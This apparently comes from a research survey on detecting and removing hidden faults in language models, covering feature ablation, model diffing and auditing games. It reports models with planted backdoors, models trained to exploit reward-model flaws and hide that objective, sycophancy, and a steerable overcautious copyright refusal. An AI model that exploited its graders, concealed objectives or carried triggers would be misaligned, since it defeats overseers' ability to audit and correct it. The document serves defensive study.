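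The table gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four groups. It includes a later test on Gemma-2-2B, reported by Shi and colleagues, in which the annotator removed 43 of 46 features. "Keyword classifier" is an alternative method that classifies each biography by its similarity to 20 chosen keywords.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random features deleted | 24.4% | 18.0% |
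| SHIFT | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Keyword classifier | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matches a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the labels SHIFT used did not distinguish gender from profession. The comparison with random deletions shows that the person's choice of what to delete mattered.

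The person had to know the task well enough to reject irrelevant features, but did not need examples of the fault or a name for it in advance. This is the fourth level of knowledge described earlier, where the developer knows only the wanted behaviour. Judging relevance is much easier for a classifier with one narrow job than for a general assistant, since almost any feature could be relevant to some request an assistant receives.

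The fault SHIFT had to find was also an easy one, because gender affected the classifier's answer on every training example. SHIFT's first step keeps only features that affect the classifier's answers on the data at hand. If a backdoor never fired on those data, this step would drop its features and the person would never see them.

SHIFT is now the basis for a benchmark that deletes the features encoding an unwanted cue, then measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data (*Aligned Training*, 2026). A higher score is meant to show that the dictionary separated the unwanted cue from the intended concept. But the score may not measure this well. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin tested the score on artificial data with known features. A reference dictionary that returned the exact activity of 4,096 true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

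### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning the wrong thing, whereas SHIFT repairs a classifier that already has. The developer chooses directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, using the same kind of projection as weight editing. The directions may come from a dictionary. Training can't use them to reduce the loss, so the model has to fit the examples another way. The developer doesn't need to change the training data or have examples of the misbehaviour that might otherwise result.

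The effect of blocking features depends on which ones are chosen. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) used a related method to fine-tune ClinicalBERT, a model for medical notes. Blocking features related to artefacts in the notes improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality, which the task depended on, made them worse.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, make two criticisms of concept ablation. Someone has to identify the unwanted concept, and removing it completely also takes away information that the model may need for legitimate work. Their alternative, GRASP, finds a direction without a dictionary or a label:

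1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Find the single strongest pattern in that change, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u (the top singular vectors of ΔW).
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, subtracting that pattern from every gradient.

If g is the gradient for a weight matrix, the third step replaces it with

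g′ = g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

The model keeps whatever it already had along this pattern, but fine-tuning can't add to it. The reasoning is that an unwanted persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task itself involves many different skills that push in different ways. Let s be the strength of the shared push, t the strength of the average push from the task, and r the number of roughly equal skills that the task involves. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the pattern they find matches the unwanted one to at least

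1 − 2t/(s√r)

minus a term for noise that shrinks as the dataset grows. A perfect match is 1. With t one-fifth of s and 16 skills, the bound is 0.9 before noise.

When a 32-billion-parameter coding model was fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the task. It reduced misalignment about fivefold in a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. It also more than halved the political drift from training on financial advice with a right-wing slant.

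These are strong results for a method that receives no description of the fault, but the proof assumes that every training example carries the unwanted trait and that the trait influences training much more strongly than the task does. A backdoor that an attacker placed in 1% of the examples would violate the first assumption. If the task produced the strongest pattern, GRASP would block part of the task instead. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that a developer can inspect the pattern and judge whether to remove it, but this again requires someone to interpret what the search has found.

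### What happens when the blocked features are too few

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice while blocking some of its features, to try to stop it from becoming misaligned on other subjects. To choose the features, they first let a copy become misaligned, then used a dictionary and 44 test prompts to find 20 that could both cause and reverse the misbehaviour. Developers must therefore observe the misbehaviour before they can use this method.

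In a second round of fine-tuning, they penalised these features only when they moved in the harmful direction. For a feature k that becomes more active with misalignment, the penalty is

ReLU(z_k(current model) − z_k(original model))²

and for a feature that becomes less active the two terms change places. The penalty is zero as long as the feature stays on the safe side of its original value.

Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Also freezing the layers after the blocked one worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence. Penalising the features chosen for financial advice also worked in other subjects. At one setting, it lowered misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data.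 Penalising random features did not help.

These results came after one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several more, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent it. They repeated their search on the misaligned model and found new features in the same layer that could also steer its behaviour. Blocking these as well kept misalignment lower, which suggests that it had returned through features other than the original 20.

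A list of features can be good enough to suppress a behaviour and still leave the model other ways to produce it. A developer who blocks a direction without knowing what behaviour to test for would not notice if the behaviour came back.

### Steering vectors found without a concept

Another way to find unknown behaviours is to change the model's activations and see what it does. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a project from 2024, automated this. It adds a vector v to an early layer and adjusts v to make the activations in a later layer change as much as possible:

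max over ‖v‖ = R of ‖h_late(x, v) − h_late(x, 0)‖

Here x is a prompt, h_late is the later layer's activation vector and R is the fixed size of v. The formula doesn't include any concept or desired answer. A person runs the model with each vector and reads the output to see what changed.

This search resembles the inner search in latent adversarial training, except that it looks for a large change instead of a bad answer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Using a single prompt, it found vectors that overrode safety training, triggered planted backdoors and brought out hidden abilities. Random vectors of the same size mostly led the model to rephrase its usual answer, so the search was finding unusual directions.

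A developer who suspects that a model has a backdoor would want to find it without knowing the trigger. But the vectors may push the model into internal states that no prompt could produce, so a strange answer doesn't prove that the model would ever give it in use. The vector size R must also be chosen carefully, since a vector that is too small changes little and one that is too large produces gibberish.

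Removing a behaviour found this way is harder than finding it. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a later project from the same training programme, started from a vector that made a model write code and found more than 800 others with very similar effects, all perpendicular to it and to one another. If a developer projected one of these directions out of the model, the others would be untouched.

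### Activity that the dictionary does not explain

A removal based on a dictionary can only be as complete as the dictionary. The simplest check is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that no combination of features reproduces. The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia-70M left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. This error is larger in larger models. According to Shi and colleagues, dictionaries with up to 33.5 million features left up to 35% of the variance unexplained in a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

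Enlarging the dictionary helps less and less. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the unexplained share followed

0.186 + 2.708 · M^(−0.317)

where M is the number of features. By this formula, a dictionary with 131,000 features leaves about 25% unexplained and one with a million leaves about 22%. The share never falls below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation and a different kind of dictionary might do better. The errors also tend to occur on the same texts whatever the dictionary's size, so training a larger one is not an independent second check.

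The unexplained part of the activations can affect what the model does. When Marks and colleagues removed the reconstruction errors from Pythia's main stream of activations, they severely disrupted the model. Even a small share of the variance can have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), whose work the survey describes, split the activations for a concept into a small component, with about 6 or 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the small component with that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. They did not measure how much of the small component an ordinary dictionary captures, but their result shows that the part of the activations with 90% of the variance can account for less than 90% of the behaviour.

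### Concepts too rare to get an entry

Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing ordinary text, so common concepts come first. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a mathematical account of this. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic concepts, each present in a share pᵢ of the inputs. Under further conditions on how the concepts combine, a well-trained dictionary with m entries is certain to include concept i if

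pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant and T(m) is the combined share of all the concepts after the m most common. To be sure of a place, a concept has to be common compared with everything the dictionary lacks room for, added together. If the concept in position i has a share proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number of concepts grows only with the square root of m, so doubling it takes a dictionary four times as large. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more concepts than the theorem guarantees, but rare ones still came last.

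Korznikov and colleagues tested how well dictionaries recover known directions by making artificial activations from 3,200 of them, some much more common than others. Two standard kinds of dictionary, each with 3,200 entries, explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and these were almost all among the most common. Other designs recovered up to 43%. Shi and colleagues point out that the artificial directions had none of the correlations found in real data, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

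Researchers can test dictionaries on networks trained on board games, because they can list the facts about a position that such a network should represent. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. The best dictionary scored 0.48 for how well single features matched these facts, while classifiers trained on each fact scored 0.98. The model contained the information, but by this measure about half of it had no matching feature.

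A backdoor's trigger may be rarer than any of these. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents among 260 billion tokens were enough to plant a backdoor. Researchers often train a dictionary on about 500 million tokens. A random sample of that size from the poisoned data would contain, on average,

250 × 0.5 / 260 ≈ 0.5

poisoned documents. About 62% of all such samples would contain none, and most of the rest would have just one. If the developer trains the dictionary on other text, it will probably never encounter the trigger.

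### Features that go silent

A search can miss a concept even when the dictionary has an entry for it. In the French recipe example, the penalty was lower for using one specific feature than two general ones, so the "recipe" feature did not activate. Researchers call it absorption when a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover.

Chanin and colleagues showed that the usual loss rewards it. Take a general concept with direction w₁ and a specific one with direction w₂, at right angles, where the specific concept never occurs without the general one. When both are present, the activation is w₁ + w₂. The dictionary can shift a share δ of the general concept into the specific entry, which then becomes w₂ + δw₁. The reconstruction is still exact:

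(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

but the total activity falls from 2 to 2 − δ. The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature is completely silent whenever the specific concept is present.

Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responded to words beginning with S, but not to "short", which had its own feature. Deleting the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, so that feature had taken over the first-letter information. Across many dictionaries, the average rate of this absorption in the spelling task reached about 35%.

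Suppose a developer finds a feature for deceiving users and deletes it. If a more specific feature, for deceiving users about test results, had absorbed part of the general one, that kind of deception would remain. The developer would not have seen this in the texts that activated the general feature, because it did not activate on deception about test results.

Larger dictionaries have usually made absorption worse, but this may not continue. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predicted that lost general features would return once a dictionary was large enough, and tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The drop in accuracy disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features per text. Absorption may therefore result partly from describing each text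 with too few features, which developers can correct.

### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary listed everything in a model, training a new dictionary on the same model should give the same list. Earlier studies found that changing only the random seed can change which features the dictionary contains. How much the features differ between runs depends on the dictionary. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of the features in a small dictionary of 3,072 entries had a close match in a second run.

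Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components, an older method. The remaining dictionary features depended on the choice of text.

The unstable features may not matter much for ordinary behaviour. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the stable ones carry most of what a model needs for its predictions, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They also found that the unstable features tend to lie in the same small region of activation space from run to run, even when their individual directions differ. A developer might therefore do better to remove the region than any single feature in it.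 However, many backdoor triggers are also rare, superficial patterns. Stability helps to identify the features that matter on typical text, but a developer who relies on it could miss a hidden fault that has no effect there.

### Why an empty search does not certify a model

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet included features described as responding to deception, power-seeking and security holes in code. One would expect such features in any model trained on a wide range of text, so finding them doesn't show that the model has a fault. A developer needs to know when these features affect the model's behavior, and a list of features doesn't include that information.

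An empty search is harder still to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of fault, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If it would find the fault half the time, an empty result lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of fault, and a search for faults finds nothing. If the search would find that kind of fault nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 1.1%. If the search can't find that kind of fault at all, the chance is still 10%. The developer sees the same empty list either way, so the list doesn't show which figure applies.

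The search's success rate on faults like the one in question is unknown. Researchers can measure it for faults they plant, but those may be unusually easy to find. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that sparse dictionaries have shown some promise for simple unintended cues, but often fail on data unlike their training data. The inputs that trigger a hidden fault are likely to be unlike that training data.

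If a search finds no faults, repeating it with another seed or a larger dictionary may add little evidence that there are none. A fault that is too rare for one dictionary to capture will probably be too rare for the next, because they all tend to capture common concepts. Dictionaries of different sizes also leave errors on the same texts. If the failures were independent, two searches that each find half of all faults would together miss only a quarter.

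## Comparing two versions of a model to find what changed

Even when a dictionary has an entry for a fault, that entry may be hidden among thousands of harmless ones. A second model that lacks the fault makes the search much easier. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model it trusts, or a customer downloads a fine-tuned model whose original is public. The fault must then lie in the difference between the two versions, so the developer can ignore most of what they share.

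Researchers call comparing two versions of a model "model diffing", after the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. The developer doesn't need to name the fault, have examples of it or know what triggers it, but does need a reference model and some reason to believe that the reference model doesn't have the fault. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that such a comparison might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release.

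Developers who have a clean reference can also remove the fault by going back to it, but this crude fix loses everything useful the model learned in later training. Diffing is therefore worthwhile only if it can identify which part of the change to undo.

### Subtracting the weights

If W_base is a weight matrix in the original model and W_post is the same matrix after fine-tuning, then

ΔW = W_post − W_base

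contains everything that fine-tuning did to it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split this change into patterns, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As in GRASP, each pattern has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength σᵢ. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They run ordinary conversations through the model to measure the normal range of activity along each direction, then flag any input whose activity falls outside that range.

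The method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered outputs in tests on nine kinds of backdoored model, which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. It raised false alarms on less than 1% of harmless inputs and used none of the data that had planted the backdoors. However, it cannot flag a trigger that nobody uses.

The same directions can also roughly show what a model was fine-tuned on. In popular open models, Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Steering with these directions also brought back some of the hazardous knowledge that one model had unlearned, which is more evidence that the unlearning had only suppressed it.

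### A dictionary for two models

Subtracting weights works only if both models have the same architecture. A crosscoder, which is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once, doesn't have this restriction. For models A and B, it works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations, x^A and x^B.
2. Encode each activation as a list of feature values, average the two lists, and keep only the largest values. The resulting list z describes both activations.
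3. Use z to rebuild x^A with one decoder and x^B with another. Each feature i therefore has a direction in model A, dᵢ^A, and a direction in model B, dᵢ^B.

If a feature helps to rebuild only A's activations, training has little reason to give it a long direction in B. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ^A‖ / (‖dᵢ^A‖ + ‖dᵢ^B‖)

A feature with length 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B has a value of 0.9, so it belongs mostly to A. A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 0 means it belongs to B.

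Training favours shared features because they reduce the error for both models at once, which makes differences harder to find. In a crosscoder for Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, the 500 features most biased towards Llama averaged only 0.89 on a scale where 1 means a feature is exclusive to Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Features reserved for Llama can't be used to rebuild Qwen, so their value is exactly 1.

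On artificial data with known differences, this version found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can check them, but will never look at a feature the search missed.

### Comparing models from different companies

Earlier work had used crosscoders only to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The table shows the main features they found in only one model of a pair.

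| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square; adding the feature produces propaganda, subtracting it a more truthful answer |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Adding it turns a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority |
| gpt-oss-20b | Refusal on copyright grounds | Adding it makes the model refuse even a sandwich recipe; subtracting it stops the refusals |
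| gpt-oss-20b | ChatGPT identity | Adding it makes the model say that it is ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Much the same as in Qwen3-8B |

Subtracting the copyright feature caused gpt-oss-20b to try to reproduce protected texts, but it mostly made them up. The feature therefore controls the refusal rather than the model's memory of the texts.

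To check that the features were exclusive, the researchers steered both models of the first pair on 30 prompts. The two ideological features had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. This means that Llama has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's Communist Party feature, though it may still contain information about the party's positions.

Jiralerspong and Bricken call the method a "first step" and say it is not "infallible". Most of the features it marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They found the features in the table by searching automatic descriptions for anything potentially concerning, then testing the candidates by steering. Earlier research had also led them to expect the ideological features. They hadn't known about the copyright difference, so that feature is better evidence that the method can reveal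 something nobody was looking for.

The results also vary from run to run. Three crosscoders trained with different random seeds all found the broad Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature. Narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, were similarly unreliable.

A comparison like this also lacks a reference model known to be free of faults. If both companies' models learned the same fault from the same web pages, the crosscoder would probably classify it as shared.

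### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, a much simpler comparison can reveal a lot. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations. They then translated this difference into words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered questions.

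One of the team's models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the team translated its activation difference into words, they included "cat" and "kitty". When the team steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about coffee for cat lovers, although neither the web texts nor the request had anything to do with cats.

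The team repeated the test on 33 model organisms and gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With the results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results did less well on details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

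Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favoring cakes in every context. To test this, they reset each fine-tuned model's activity along the difference direction to its original level. All three models tested then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text.

This explanation suggests that such traces are unreliable. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened them considerably, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. This strengthens the earlier worry that planted faults are unrealistically easy to find, since a tool may do well on narrowly fine-tuned models but miss a fault from ordinary training.

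### Comparing the outputs alone

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, introduce a method that copes better with mixed training data and doesn't need access to a model's activations. Before choosing its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each piece of text x and each token v, Diff Mining calculates how much fine-tuning has raised the score:

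Δ^v(x) = ℓ^v_fine-tuned(x) − ℓ^v_base(x)

One method compares the scores that two versions of a model give to possible next tokens. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from one version to the other, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. This can reveal a change too small to show up in the model's answers, because a token may become much more likely and still be very unlikely.

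In tests with up to two unrelated texts for every fine-tuning text, Diff Mining always found more relevant tokens than the activation method. It was also more useful to an agent trying to identify the subject.

Kocher and colleagues then tried a harder case. Other researchers had trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, and had then trained it to hide this. A single pass over ordinary web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including these:

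| Rank | Token | Related bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kotlin | Reward models penalise nullable types in code written in Kotlin |
| 8 | chocolate | Reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| 9 | aluminum | Reward models like to see an element's atomic number in brackets |
| 12 | decimal | Reward models prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |

This is a good result for a search done without a description of the fault. But the researchers matched the tokens to biases they already knew. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" might conclude that someone had trained the model on recipes. To find the bias, the auditor would have to ask the model for recipes for various dishes and notice that it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

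The results also depend on the text used. One bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared in the ranking when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. Mathematics problems revealed another bias, about writing probabilities as odds. A developer who doesn't know what kind of text will reveal a fault would have to try many. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which rules out most comparisons between companies.

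### From finding a direction to removing the behaviour

Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, because the change is small and adds little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training the dictionary to predict the difference between the models as well. If a and b are activations from the original and fine-tuned models, they add the loss

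L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base)z_Δ‖²

where D_ft and D_base are the two decoders. The list z_Δ contains only features that the dictionary doesn't set aside as shared, so the shared ones can't absorb the difference.

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms, including models with false beliefs, models with emergent misalignment and the model that loved cats. For each, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model. Steering with at least one of these features changed the relevant behaviour in all ten models, while the best earlier crosscoder found such features in six. When the researchers compared two identical copies of a model, every feature outside the shared set had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

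Removing the behaviours was harder than finding the features. Adding the main misalignment feature to the original model readily made it misbehave, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model suppressed the misbehaviour less effectively. Steering the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, though subtracting the feature made it say it had no favourite animal when asked directly. Kassem and colleagues also studied a model that made a false claim about an abortion vote in Kansas, using a dictionary trained without any of the fine-tuning data. The model still made the claim after they subtracted the feature.

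The misaligned models had a second new feature, which controlled refusals. Subtracting it made the models comply with harmful requests. Developers therefore can't safely subtract every feature that fine-tuning added or strengthened. They first have to find out what each one does.

The misalignment feature also worked in the original model, as in Wang's work with GPT-4o, so reversing the changes between the two versions would make the behaviour dormant again without removing it.

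Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, got stronger but uneven results with backdoors. They ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity differed most. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. They then suppressed these features in models with four other backdoors. The table shows how much this reduced attack success for two of the five features.

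| Backdoor | Suppressing feature 25828 | Suppressing feature 33881 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 81% | 79% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% | 96% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 5% | 42% |

The features came from other backdoors, so these results support the idea that different backdoors share some mechanisms. However, finding the features required prompts with known triggers. A defender could get such prompts by planting backdoors, as in the dummy experiments, but would still need the unknown trigger to learn which feature to suppress.

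### Differences that appear only with the trigger

Comparing activations reveals a backdoor most clearly on texts that contain the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) gave a small model (360 million parameters) a version of the 2024 code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, limited to database code. Kumar then trained a dictionary directly on the differences between the original and backdoored models' activations.

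The best feature had perfect precision, meaning that every text on which it counted as active contained the trigger. Its recall was 25%, meaning that it was active on only a quarter of the texts with the trigger. This sounds as if the feature missed most of the backdoor, but the scoring made a higher figure impossible. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of texts where its value was highest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test texts. Since 500 of the texts contained the trigger, the most that any feature could achieve was

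125 / 500 = 25%

Kumar acknowledges this. Still, the feature's 125 highest values all fell on triggered texts, while for the best crosscoder feature at the same layer, at most 2.4% did. But Kumar tested only an older type of crosscoder, and newer ones might do better.

The experiment shows that the dictionary has a feature for the backdoor, but finding that feature is the larger problem for a developer. Kumar chose the best feature from as many as 30,720 by checking which texts contained the trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do that.

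A backdoor is in the weights whether or not anything triggers it, so comparing the weights of two versions doesn't require texts that trigger it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same five backdoors, all planted in Qwen3.5-4B. Some backdoors responded to a trigger phrase and others to a topic. One made the model bring up whales whenever somebody asked about classical music.

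Their best method takes the strongest directions in the weight change, estimates how the model's later layers would transform them, and translates the result into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word related to the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten. Diff Mining, which compares the two models' outputs, also worked well on the standard backdoors. The model with one whale backdoor never mentioned whales without the trigger, but the backdoor still raised the word's probability enough for Diff Mining to rank it first.

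These rankings measure how prominent the right word is, which is useful for comparing methods, but a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also occurred in the controls, and no single method resisted both evasions the researchers tested.

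### When comparison fails

Most of these methods assume that the reference model is clean, but often nobody has a clean one. For example, a company may release only the final version of its model. Zhong and Raghunathan analysed models' weights directly, without subtracting an earlier version. Their method detected triggers perfectly in some models and did little better than chance in others.

If the fault dates from pretraining, both versions contain it and the comparison cancels it out. Li and Kim used this effect to isolate backdoors they had planted, by subtracting two copies of a suspect model. Here it would hide a backdoor planted by 250 poisoned web pages, or an ability learned from ordinary text. A version from before pretraining would not contain the fault, but its weights would be random, so the comparison would show the whole model as changed.

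A good reference version therefore has to be early enough to lack the fault but late enough that developers can interpret how it differs from the finished model. A developer who doesn't know when the fault arose could save copies throughout training and compare each with the next, as Kumar recommends for fine-tuning, but a buyer who receives only the finished model can't do this.

A comparison can sometimes reveal a specific change even when the two models differ in many other ways. Minder and colleagues could still identify false beliefs from narrow fine-tuning when their reference model predated chat training, so that the comparison also included all the effects of that training. The narrow fine-tuning came last and left stronger traces. A fault that arose during chat training would be much harder to find among the many changes the developer intended. The comparison of Llama with Qwen had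 a similar problem. Its crosscoder reserved 5% of its 131,072 features as exclusive, which produced more than 6,500 candidates, most of which meant little.

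## Audits of models with a hidden behaviour

Comparing two versions of a model may give a developer clues, such as the word "chocolate", without explaining what is wrong. Auditors try to describe the fault in a sentence or two by questioning the model, examining its activations and sometimes searching its training data. If the description is right, the developer knows what to remove and can start collecting examples for the methods that need them.

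Researchers use auditing games to measure how well audits can find a hidden behaviour. One team plants a fault in a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

### A model that learned to please its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The Llama model with 52 invented biases, some of which Diff Mining recovered, is a copy of Marks's model.

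Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, made the copy in three stages:

1. They trained the model on invented documents describing the 52 biases.
2. They had it write several answers to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the answers that exploited the most biases. (Marks's team had used example answers and reinforcement learning.)
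3. They used an automated interrogator to draw out confessions, then trained the model to answer the same questions without confessing.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage. The finished model exploited these as well, although its training had only included descriptions of them, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. One of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that training might have distorted a model's behaviour, so pursuing the objective included hiding it.

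Marks's team could still get some information out of the original model. When they had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases, and 11.4% did when they had it complete a text about the assistant in the third person. Both methods almost always failed on the copy. A sparse dictionary was more promising. One of its features was active when the copy acted on its biases, whether by quoting a country's population or recommending a film. But the feature also responded to chemistry and machine learning, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues don't know whether it would have led auditors to the objective.

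AI agents can play the same game repeatedly, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the original model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both essential. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent.

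Researchers told a second agent which behaviour to look for, and it wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The two agents worked on different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that testing for a known fault is much easier than working out what the fault is.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

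Results from one model may depend on how its makers planted the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B that covers 14 behaviours. These include giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects.

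The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing. The first trained them on rewritten answers with the confession removed. The second, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Using every combination for 14 behaviours produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

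The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model. The team added one further tool at a time and ran each combination 16 times per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
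| Text completion, with many inputs written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are "black-box" tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. The helper, or scaffold, was decisive. Without it, the agent did not try text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it could have.

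Tools that read or change activations helped most with models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO models, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

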